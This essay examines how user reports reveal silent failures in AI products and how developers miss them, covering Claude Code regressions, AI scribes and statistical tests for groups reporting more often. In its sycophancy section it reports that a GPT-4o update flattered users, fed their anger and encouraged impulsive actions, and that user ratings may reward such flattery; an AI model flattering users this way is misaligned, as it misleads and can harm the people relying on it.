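Their other two detailed cases illustrate the same point about attention. Hotel guests on Booking.com found that giving the lowest mark in every category still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could prove it, but the site gave them no way to talk to one another, and the discovery got little publicity. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forum and attracted wide coverage, although they never proved the charge and a court dismissed their case. Booking.com eventually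 lowered its minimum score to 1, which suggests an audit can work without much publicity.

How far a post spreads depends partly on who posts it, so its reach is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Reach also affects how many people test for the failure. Suppose a failure affects one user in 100, and one in 50 of the affected people who see a post about it will run a test. A post that reaches 100,000 people will bring in about 20 testers, while one that reaches 300 will probably bring in none. A small post may bring in more testers if it circulates among people with a rare speech condition who follow each other, but then the news may not spread beyond them.

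Much of this work is unpaid, and it falls most heavily on people with a reason to care. DeVos and colleagues found it easier than expected to recruit people from marginalised groups and harder to recruit men. They suspect the subject seemed less relevant to people it didn't affect. One participant wanted an easy way to report problems and was "not going to go out of [their] way" to find someone to tell. Shen and colleagues suggest rewards, but warn that these could make people's contributions less spontaneous or weaken their existing motivation.

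Pooling evidence doesn't settle what counts as harm. One of DeVos and colleagues' participants thought the search results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. One believed that if all firefighters were white men, a search should show white men. Others wanted more variety than the real world offers. A vote would show only which view was more common among those users, and a small minority could lose every time. Complaints about a missing voice are easier to agree on, since hardly anyone thinks a phone should remove a child's voice from a call to her grandmother.

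## Why developers miss failures that users report

Twitter's users could complain in public, where the press and the company's engineers saw their posts. Most complaints about a product go to a support desk or through a feedback button. Staff sort them and choose some to investigate. An engineer then tries to reproduce the problem, compares it with the company's own test results and looks for a cause to fix. A failure that affects everybody usually makes it through every step, but one that affects few people or occurs only in unusual conditions can be dropped at any of them.

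Few companies publish what happened between the complaints and the repair. An unusually detailed account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is a tool in which the company's Claude models write and edit software. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered its quality for some users:

| Change | In effect | Who could be affected | What they noticed |
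|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out early |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of three Claude models | Worse code |

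None of these changes produced an error message. They affected different people on different dates, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Claude Code's users are also more technical than most people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun editing code before researching the problem. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes. A parent whose phone removes a child's voice has no such files to analyse. If programmers' complaints took weeks to produce repairs, those from ordinary callers are likely to fare worse.

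### Telling a fault from bad luck

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. A language model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time, so some users will have a run of bad results even when nothing has changed.

Suppose 100,000 people each give a coding tool 20 tasks a week, and it fails on 10% of them. The average user sees two failures a week. By chance alone, about 4,300 users will see five or more, and may well conclude that the tool has got worse. Now suppose a fault raises the failure rate to 30% for 1,000 of these users:

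| Users | Number | Five or more failures in one week | Five or more in both of two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 1,000 | 762 | 581 |
| Without the fault | 99,000 | 4,274 | 185 |

The number of people having a bad week rises by only 17%, and 85% of all those having one don't have the fault. An engineer who picked one of their complaints at random would probably find nothing wrong. But among people who have two bad weeks in a row, 76% have the fault, because an uneven failure keeps affecting the same people, while chance rarely produces two bad weeks in a row. A company that links each user's reports over time is therefore much more likely to find the failure than one that only counts complaints.

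### Whose complaint gets attention

Staff also have to decide which complaints are worth an engineer's time. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in checking AI products for harmful behaviour. One machine-learning engineer said that companies normally discard the answers of a paid rater who keeps disagreeing with the others. When the task is to find harm, that rater may be the only one who noticed it, and a majority vote would remove the evidence.

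All 12 participants nevertheless said they needed clear numbers to convince their managers and colleagues. When developers asked one researcher what percentage of users disliked their recommendations, the researcher had only a complicated story to offer. A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". But five participants involved users partly to collect quotations that would persuade colleagues, and one said users' bad experiences motivated business owners more than graphs did.

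Eight of the 12 said companies put some users' problems ahead of others'. One said priority depended on "yelling power" and expected the business team to favour a group from a major research institute over a single user from a community college. Another described a vicious cycle in which data scientists would not approve a study with a new community without large-scale evidence, which did not exist because the company had never considered these people as users.

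The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but they can't show how many valid reports get lost. The participants all worked in the United States and cared about the problem, and three had taken it on even though it wasn't part of their job. Companies without employees like these probably lose more valid reports.

### When engineers can't reproduce the failure

In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny) responded on Hacker News to a detailed complaint about an apparent drop in reasoning. Cherny attributed it to a change in what the screen displayed and to two new defaults, and explained how to reverse them. When a user objected that the problem also occurred at high effort, Cherny asked for the ID numbers of reports sent through the tool, to see "if there's an issue, or if it's within variance".

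Another user posted five sessions. Cherny read them all and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. In the steps where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suggested a setting that would force it to reason for a fixed amount, but the user tried this and soon reported similar results. Anthropic later gave three causes, which did not include this lack of reasoning. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was active at the time and may have contributed.

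The five reports quickly ruled out a cause that had seemed likely, though they didn't solve the problem. Without them, Cherny would have had only the user's word that the setting was on high. Anthropic later said it was able to find and fix the faults because of users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

The reasoning bug shows how a failure can go unnoticed by a company's own staff. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model has a record of why it made each change. To make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, Anthropic added code meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, the code deleted the reasoning again at every later step, and Claude Code kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier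 changes.

An engineer who opened a new session to check a complaint would not have triggered the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by employees. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

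The same bug probably also made users reach their usage limits faster, because each deletion forced Claude Code to process text it could otherwise have reused. Users reported this as a separate problem. A company that sends complaints about limits to its billing team and complaints about quality to its engineers could easily miss the connection.

### Requests that went to the wrong servers

Anthropic had been through something similar the previous summer. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the computers and software that run its models lowered the quality of some answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes them:

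- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting corrupted some of the text from three models, for between four and nine days depending on the model.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares code to run on a particular chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

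Users on different hardware saw different symptoms at different rates, so the reports didn't point to one cause. The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected only a "small percentage" of requests (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It got worse on August 29.

The share of affected requests also understates what some people experienced. Anthropic said that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and that their later messages were likely to go to the same server. A fault that spoils 1% of requests could therefore give every user an occasional bad answer or give a few users only bad answers.

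In *Anthropic* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules made diagnosis harder. The rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The limits also mean that engineers learn less about failures that users don't notice or don't bother to report.

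### Good results from the company's own tests

A company's tests can miss a failure because they contain too few examples of it, or none. Anthropic instructed its model to keep its text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

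Developers can easily miss a drop in a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. With separate random samples of tasks, a developer would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number. But no number of tasks would reveal the reasoning bug if every test began with a new session.

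Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer counts a recovery as a success, even though the user may have seen the mistake or paid for the extra work.

Usage figures can be just as misleading. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog and, after complaints, added startup notices and a control for changing the setting, but most users kept medium effort.

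Most users may have kept the medium setting because they were satisfied, but they may also have missed the notices or trusted the company's choice, since people tend to keep defaults. One user who replied to bcherny learned of the change only after the quality of the work had "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day repairing the damage. Anthropic eventually sided with the people who complained, although most users had not chosen what they were asking for. The medium setting may still have suited people with simple tasks, so the dispute was partly about what the product should do by default.

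### A failure that anyone could post

OpenAI reversed a faulty change to ChatGPT much faster. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

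Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, say this failure came to light so quickly because it seemed to affect all kinds of users, and because a screenshot of absurd flattery was easy to make and funny to share. They add that other serious failures affect only a small share of users and would never make a popular post. For example, a transcript that gets one person's medicine wrong means little to anyone who didn't hear the original.

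According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers said before the update's release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

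User feedback may even have helped cause the failure. For this update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Ratings can also reward other silent failures, since someone who doesn't notice that a summary is false may give it a thumbs-up for being short and clear.

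OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". It could still fix this failure for everyone by restoring the old version. A failure is harder to fix this way when the update helps most people and harms a few, because the majority would lose the improvement.

### When the complaint is mistaken

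Developers have good reason to doubt some complaints that a model has got worse. In mid-2023, users said GPT-4 had become "lazier" and "dumber". Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, replied that the company made each version smarter than the last, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports. He hypothesized that people noticed more problems the more they used the model.

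*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions, including whether certain numbers were prime. In the first version of the study, accuracy on the prime-number questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023).

But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. It found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". So most of the apparent collapse was a change in the model's usual guess.

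Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two tests of GPT-4 gave different results partly because they used different composites. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors, but the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version recognised as even.

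The study also reported a drop of more than 40% in how often GPT-4's code ran without changes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that in some cases the newer model had only added an explanation around the code, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). A person can ignore the extra text, but a program that runs the whole answer as code may crash.

Both sides were therefore partly right. According to the critique, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the study didn't show a loss of ability. For users, the effect can be the same, because a change in behaviour can break a way of working they took a long time to develop. James Zou, one of the study's three researchers, told Fortune (2023) that tuning a model for some tasks can make it worse at others. Neither the study nor the critique supported the rumour that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model to save money.

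Willison (2023) was among the sceptics in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*. He thought people were probably seeing more flaws because the novelty had worn off, though he also criticised OpenAI for not publishing release notes. But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

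A company can do harm by assuming users are mistaken when they are right. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Anthropic's early statements implied that users were largely to blame, and some customers felt "gaslit". One programmer said the experience made people question the quality of their own work. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and said it had fully documented the causes.

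Checking every complaint creates privacy problems. In the example of 100,000 users, an engineer who read the sessions of everyone who had a bad week would read those of between five and six users with nothing wrong for each user with the fault. Those sessions could contain trade secrets or personal messages. A recording of a phone call is even more sensitive because it includes someone who may not have complained or agreed to let anybody listen. Asking users for permission and specific examples makes sense, even though it misses people who never send any.

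### From many reports to one cause

An ordinary software bug report can include a stack trace, which lists the functions the program was running when it failed. With that list, a single report may be enough to find the mistake. A neural network that deletes a voice produces no such record, so developers have to compare many cases to find what they have in common.

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, a tool for finding AI errors using people's reports of failures. The researchers started with a model that judged whether people in photographs were wearing glasses and was right more than 99% of the time. They showed paid online workers photographs it had got wrong and collected 163 short descriptions of what might have caused the errors. Deblinder arranged the words in these reports on a map, with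 related terms such as "frames" and "rims" close together.

Ten people who had experience building AI models used the map to look for patterns. Seven suspected thin, clear or rimless frames, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes. The researchers then retrained the model with 673 extra pictures, many showing clear glasses or partly covered faces. For almost every size of training set, this model did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary extra pictures, though the benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

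Cabrera and colleagues warn that reports alone can't prove a pattern. Because reports include only failures, a hundred complaints about clear glasses don't show that the model handles clear glasses worse than dark ones. The people reporting may also be wrong about the cause, since the glasses in those pictures might all have sat low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets developers find new pictures of clear glasses and count the errors, or darken the frames in a picture and see whether the model's answer changes. A family can run the same kind of check by switching noise suppression on and off for both an adult and a child.

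This is good evidence that written reports can lead to a useful repair, but the online workers had an easier task than users of a real product would, because the researchers had already found the mistakes. The method also works best when people can understand the model's inputs and outputs, and Cabrera and colleagues doubt that it would suit signal processing in general. A child's missing voice is easier to describe than most faults in a signal, but its cause may still be hard to find. They mention that when a product passes data through several models in a row, an accurate report of a failure may not show which model caused it.

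### A report that someone else can reproduce

The most useful report gives a stranger enough information to produce the same failure. For a voice that disappears from calls, it might look like this:

| What to include | Example | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Phone model, system version, app version, date and time of the call | An update may have introduced or fixed the fault |
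| Settings | Speakerphone on, noise suppression on, built-in microphone | Staff may be using different settings |
| Input | A recording of the child reading one sentence, and how far away the child sat | Engineers can play the same sound into their own phone |
| Expected result | The grandmother hears the whole sentence | Staff may not know what the child said |
| Actual result | She hears the parent but not the child, with a recording from her end if possible | "Bad sound" could describe a dozen faults |
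| How often | Five of six calls with suppression on, none of six with it off | One good call doesn't show that the fault has gone |

Dates matter because faults at several companies lasted only days or weeks, so an engineer who tests today's version may find nothing wrong. Records can also disappear. One Claude Code user warned in the thread with bcherny that the tool deletes old session logs by default, leaving most people with only their memories of how it used to perform.

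A report should separate what happened from what the user thinks caused it. If a user reports only that "Clear Calling is broken", the report may go to a team that finds Clear Calling working, whereas "The child could not be heard" is useful even if Clear Calling was not the cause. A guess about the cause can still help, as it did with the glasses, if the developer can tell it is a guess.

Few people will collect all this, but a feedback button could attach the product's version and settings to the report automatically, leaving the user to supply the expected result, which only they can do. A sentence recorded for the test is a better input than a real call, because the family can send it without sharing a private conversation.

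## How to tell from reports which group is being failed

Engineers may be able to fix a fault from a single report of a problem they can reproduce, but finding out whether children's voices cut out on calls more often than adults' takes many reports and a way to compare them. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the people a product serves worst don't always complain the most.

### From one complaint to a pattern

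Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report their experiences with one product and somebody acts on the patterns. It has three parts. The evaluated system is the product, such as a captioning feature. The affected population is everyone the product affects, including people who don't use it themselves, such as the other person on a captioned call. The administrator collects the reports, and may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

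The scheme also has three components. People report specific experiences, the administrator combines the reports to learn how the product behaves, and certain results lead to action.

Many complaint systems only collect and answer reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in these complaints, although researchers have found worrying patterns in them. By contrast, analysts of VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects, look for reactions reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. A support agent who tells a parent to try a headset has dealt with one complaint, but somebody has to count how many parents got the same advice to learn anything about the phone.

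A developer that runs the reporting scheme knows when it changed the product and can repair it, but can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outsider who runs it can apply public pressure, but sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. Mozilla's RegretsReporter found that YouTube's recommendations served non-English speakers worst, but YouTube never said whether it had changed anything in response. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI product.

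### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent about one such product, Abridge, between June 2024 and October 2025.

The doctors used it in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent any comments, and one doctor sent 151, nearly a third of them. The researchers set aside praise, fragments and other comments unrelated to safety, then sorted the remaining 390 by topic. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, was about medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and missing details about how to change a dose gradually. These serious silent failures came from real appointments, whereas earlier research had mostly used simulated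 ones.

The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It appears to come mainly from one sleep specialist who sent a lot of feedback, so its size isn't good evidence that the scribe is bad at sleep disorders. When the researchers kept no more than ten comments per doctor, a sleep cluster of 13 remained. At least three of those must have come from someone else, which is too few to settle whether the scribe does worse in this field.

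The silence of the other 415 doctors is also hard to interpret. Some may have had no trouble, while others may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. These doctors chose to use the scribe and were in the room, so people who don't know they have a filter are likely to report even less.

### Comparing a group's reports with its size

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a method for finding groups that a product harms more than others. It relies on over-representation:

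over-representation = group's share of reports / group's share of users

A group with 10% of the users and 25% of the reports has an over-representation of 2.5. The method has five steps:

1. List the groups to test. They can overlap, and they need not be demographic. A phone model or a batch of vaccine can be a group.
2. Find each group's share of users.
3. Choose a threshold, β, for the over-representation that would cause concern.
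4. Update a score for every group each time a report arrives.
5. Flag any group whose score passes a limit. The limit is higher when there are more groups.

The hardest step for a phone company may be finding out what share of its users each group makes up. It knows how many phones of each model it sold, but not how many children talk on them. Even for vaccines, the researchers had to estimate the share of young men by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

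A family testing its phone can fix the number of calls in advance, but a company wants to check after every report, so it needs to score the reports with a test that stays valid however often it checks.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues compare three such tests and favour one that works like a bet. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the group's over-representation is greater than β. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

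1 + λ(x − βs)

Here s is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the method adjusts as it goes. If the group's true over-representation is β or less, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A company that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore flag a single group at $20.

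Testing 20 groups would give 20 chances of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% risk equally among the groups. Each group then has a risk of 0.25%, and the gambler must reach $400.

For the group with 10% of users and 25% of reports, with β at 1.5 and λ at 1, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. The money typically grows about 3.2% per report, so the gambler needs around 190 reports to reach $400. Testing this group alone would have taken about 95 reports. Doubling the number of groups to 40 would add only about 22 reports to the 190.

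Failures that affect small groups take much longer to detect. If the group made up 1% of users instead of 10%, and its members still sent three times as many reports per person as everyone else, the same test would need about 1,100 reports. A failure that affects people with a rare speech condition could go unflagged for a long time.

### What a high share of reports proves

A group may send more reports because it experiences more failures or because it is more likely to report them. The method uses an assumption about reporting to distinguish these two causes.

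Let Pr(Y) be the chance that a user experiences the harm and Pr(R) the chance that a user sends a report. For members of group G, the same chances are Pr(Y | G) and Pr(R | G). By Bayes' rule,

over-representation = Pr(R | G) / Pr(R)

Now let ρ be the ratio of reports to harms, Pr(R) / Pr(Y), and ρ_G the same ratio within the group. Replacing each chance of a report with the chance of harm times this ratio gives

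over-representation = [Pr(Y | G) / Pr(Y)] × [ρ_G / ρ]

The first bracket is the group's relative risk, meaning how often its members experience the harm compared with the average user. The second is how readily they report, also compared with the average. If the second bracket is at most b, and the over-representation is at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

In the paper's example, no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 1.25 times the average. If a group's over-representation is at least 1.75, its relative risk must then be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it experiences the harm at least 40% more often than average.

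You can't work out b from the reports alone, so a company could dismiss an awkward result by insisting that the group just complains a lot. But according to the formula, that would fully explain an over-representation of 1.75 only if the group sent 75% more reports per harm than average.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Some COVID-19 vaccines carry a small risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly for young men. To see how soon their method would have found this group, Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran it on the myocarditis reports in VAERS in the order they arrived. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with β set to 2 and a 10% risk of any false alarm.

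The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. With β set to 3, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on April 5, after 80 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They reasonably point out that published case studies could have led an analyst to examine myocarditis in early 2021. VAERS also receives compulsory reports from health professionals and manufacturers, as well as voluntary ones from patients. A phone company lacks this advantage because no professional examines calls for missing voices.

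The mortgage example used real loan decisions and simulated reports. It covered about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused in 2019. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. The researchers tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, under three assumptions about who would complain. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group:

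| β | Healthy finances made reporting likelier | Everyone refused sent a report | Poor finances made reporting likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first groups flagged had fared worse, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98 depending on the column and threshold. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports. The paper therefore recommends starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which is statistically valid.

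The simulation included many mistaken complaints, and the test performed well despite them. However, the chance of reporting depended only on a person's finances. No group was less inclined than another to report the same experience, so the simulation didn't test what happens when the people a system harms most don't report it.

### When the worst-served group looks average

A made-up captioning feature shows how silence can hide an uneven failure. It has 100,000 users, and one group makes up 10% of them. In a month it fails for 30% of the group and 10% of everyone else:

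| | Group (10,000 people) | Everyone else (90,000 people) | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who experience a failure | 3,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| Reports, if 1% of them report | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Reports, if the group is a third as likely to notice and report | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If a group makes up 10% of users and a feature fails them three times as often as other users, they send 25% of the reports when everyone is equally likely to report a failure. When the group's members are a third as likely as others to notice and report a failure, they send only 10% of the reports. That matches their share of users, so the group looks average in the reports despite its higher failure rate.

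Collecting more reports won't help. With β at 1.5 and λ at 1, the gambler betting on this group typically loses about 8% of the remaining money with each report, so the group looks safer the longer the company waits.

The bound still holds here, but it's too low to reveal the group's high risk. The group's over-representation is 1, so with b at 1.25 its relative risk must be at least 0.8. Its actual relative risk is 2.5, because 30% of its members experience a failure and the average is 12%. The bound can keep a company from raising a false alarm about a group that complains readily, but not from missing a group that seldom complains. For that, the company would need a lower limit on the group's reporting, which it can't get from the reports.

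Reports can get lost at every stage between a failure and a public record of it, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the biases at these stages multiply. If one group's reports are 70% as likely as others' to get through each of three stages, they are only 34% as likely to get through all three, so a threefold difference in reporting can come from much smaller differences at each stage. Some members of the group may also be unable to notice the failure, as when only the listener hears a gap in the speaker's audio.

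Comparing different kinds of complaint can sometimes correct for a group's general reluctance to report. Suppose the same 100,000 users also complain about crashes, which affect everybody equally. The quiet group sends 10 reports about captions and 10 about crashes, while everyone else sends 90 and 270. The group's ratio of caption reports to crash reports is three times everyone else's, which reveals the threefold difference in caption failures. This works only if the group is equally reluctant to report both problems. Wrong captions may be harder for the group to notice than crashes, so the comparison will probably understate the difference.

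### How unequal reporting is in practice

Drug safety has the longest record of what people fail to report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of side effects had not reached those systems. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

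Leaving out 94% of side effects wouldn't bias a comparison between groups if every group did so at the same rate. The variation in that rate is more worrying. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported, so the reporting rate ranged from 2% to 18%. That ninefold range is far larger than the threefold gap that hid the group in the example, although it is between studies rather than between groups of patients.

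Severe harm can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. Only 4% of 674 cases were reported to the national programme. But at one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs.

Newer work has not established what share of adverse drug reactions goes unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* says the extent of under-reporting is unknown and may vary with the drug and the seriousness of the reaction. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* finds that researchers still describe under-reporting in many settings.

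Some patients are also more likely to report than others. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 studies of why patients stay silent. All three studies that linked reporting to education found that better-educated patients reported more. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. The most common reason for silence, in 10 of the 13 studies, was not knowing enough, for example not recognising a side effect or not knowing that patients could report one. In six studies, people also assumed that only safe drugs reach the market or that doctors already knew about the serious side effects. Phone owners could easily make the same assumption about a default setting. The evidence is thin, because the studies are few and come from very different countries, but the direction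 of the findings is plausible.

Complaints about city streets give a better measure of the differences, because several people can report the same fallen tree. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these duplicates to measure reporting without knowing how many trees had fallen. The first report shows that the problem exists. The reports that follow, before the city deals with it, show how often people in that area report such a problem:

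reporting rate = later reports / days observed after the first report

If people in an area send 50 later reports over a combined 500 days, the area's reporting rate is 0.1 a day, and the first report of a new problem there would take an average of ten days. In New York, people in downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of people in Queens, even after Liu and colleagues accounted for the type of problem. Reporting rates were also higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

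A threefold difference in reporting is therefore realistic, at least for trees. The same calculation could work for captions on a public video, which many viewers see, but it won't work for a private call, where only one person may have been able to notice an error.

### Remedies for unequal reporting

A company can look for failures without waiting for complaints. The four main options depend on users to different degrees:

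| Remedy | Must the user notice the failure? | Must the user respond? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted survey | Yes | Yes | Some groups answer less often |
| Random checks | No | Only to give permission | Cost and privacy |
| Volunteer panel | Usually | Yes, but members have agreed to | Volunteers may not be typical |
| Developer's own tests | No | No | They cover only what the developer thinks of |

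Asking people directly raises participation but doesn't make it equal. Malden, Gee and colleagues (2024), in *A Texting- and Internet-Based Self-Reporting System for Enhanced Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, followed 2.1 million people vaccinated against COVID-19 through a Californian health system. Leaflets and posters with a code to scan recruited 1.2% of them. Text messages recruited 10.5% of those who received one, and messages in the patients' online accounts recruited 19.2%. Overall, 7.9% took part. The rate was 13.1% for white patients and between 3.9% and 7.5% for other groups. It was 10.8% in the least deprived areas and 5.1% in the most deprived. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, whose parents had to answer for them, it was 0.9%.

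A survey can still identify a group that is being failed but responds less often, because it also records people who had no problem. Suppose the captioning company surveys all its users, and 3% of the group and 9% of everyone else reply. Of the group's 300 replies, 90 describe a failure, compared with 810 of the 8,100 replies from everyone else. The failure rates among respondents are 30% and 10%, so the difference is obvious despite the unequal response. It would not show up in a count of the 900 complaints alone, because the group sent 10% of them, which is also its share of users.

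This assumes that people with and without a problem are equally likely to reply. *Safety of Four COVID-19 Vaccines*, which surveyed people in Australia by text message, warns that those with side effects may be more motivated to answer. Its survey was also only in English, missed people without smartphones and may have looked like a scam. And respondents can't report a failure they never noticed. After a call, it would make more sense to ask the grandmother whether anyone's voice dropped out than to ask the parent whether the call went well.

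Random checks don't depend on people noticing a problem. New York inspects some streets, parks and buildings on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million residents' reports with about a million inspections, leaving out those triggered by a complaint. A model trained only on the reports couldn't distinguish an area with no rats from one where nobody reports them. Its predictions barely matched the inspectors' ratings, with a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding the inspections raised the correlation to 0.53.

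*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) corrects for unequal reporting of floods by estimating the chance that an area flooded even when nobody there reported it. The correction reduced the neglect of non-white and poorer residents. The model can make this estimate because floods spread to neighbouring streets, but a voice missing from one family's calls doesn't indicate whether the family next door has the same problem.

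A random check of noise suppression would require permission from everyone on the selected calls and a person to compare the sound before and after filtering. If the feature damages 30% of one group's calls and 10% of everyone else's, about 62 calls from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates are 3% and 1%, it would take about 770 from each group. The company would have to sample a small group separately to get enough calls from it, and people who refuse permission could differ from those who give it.

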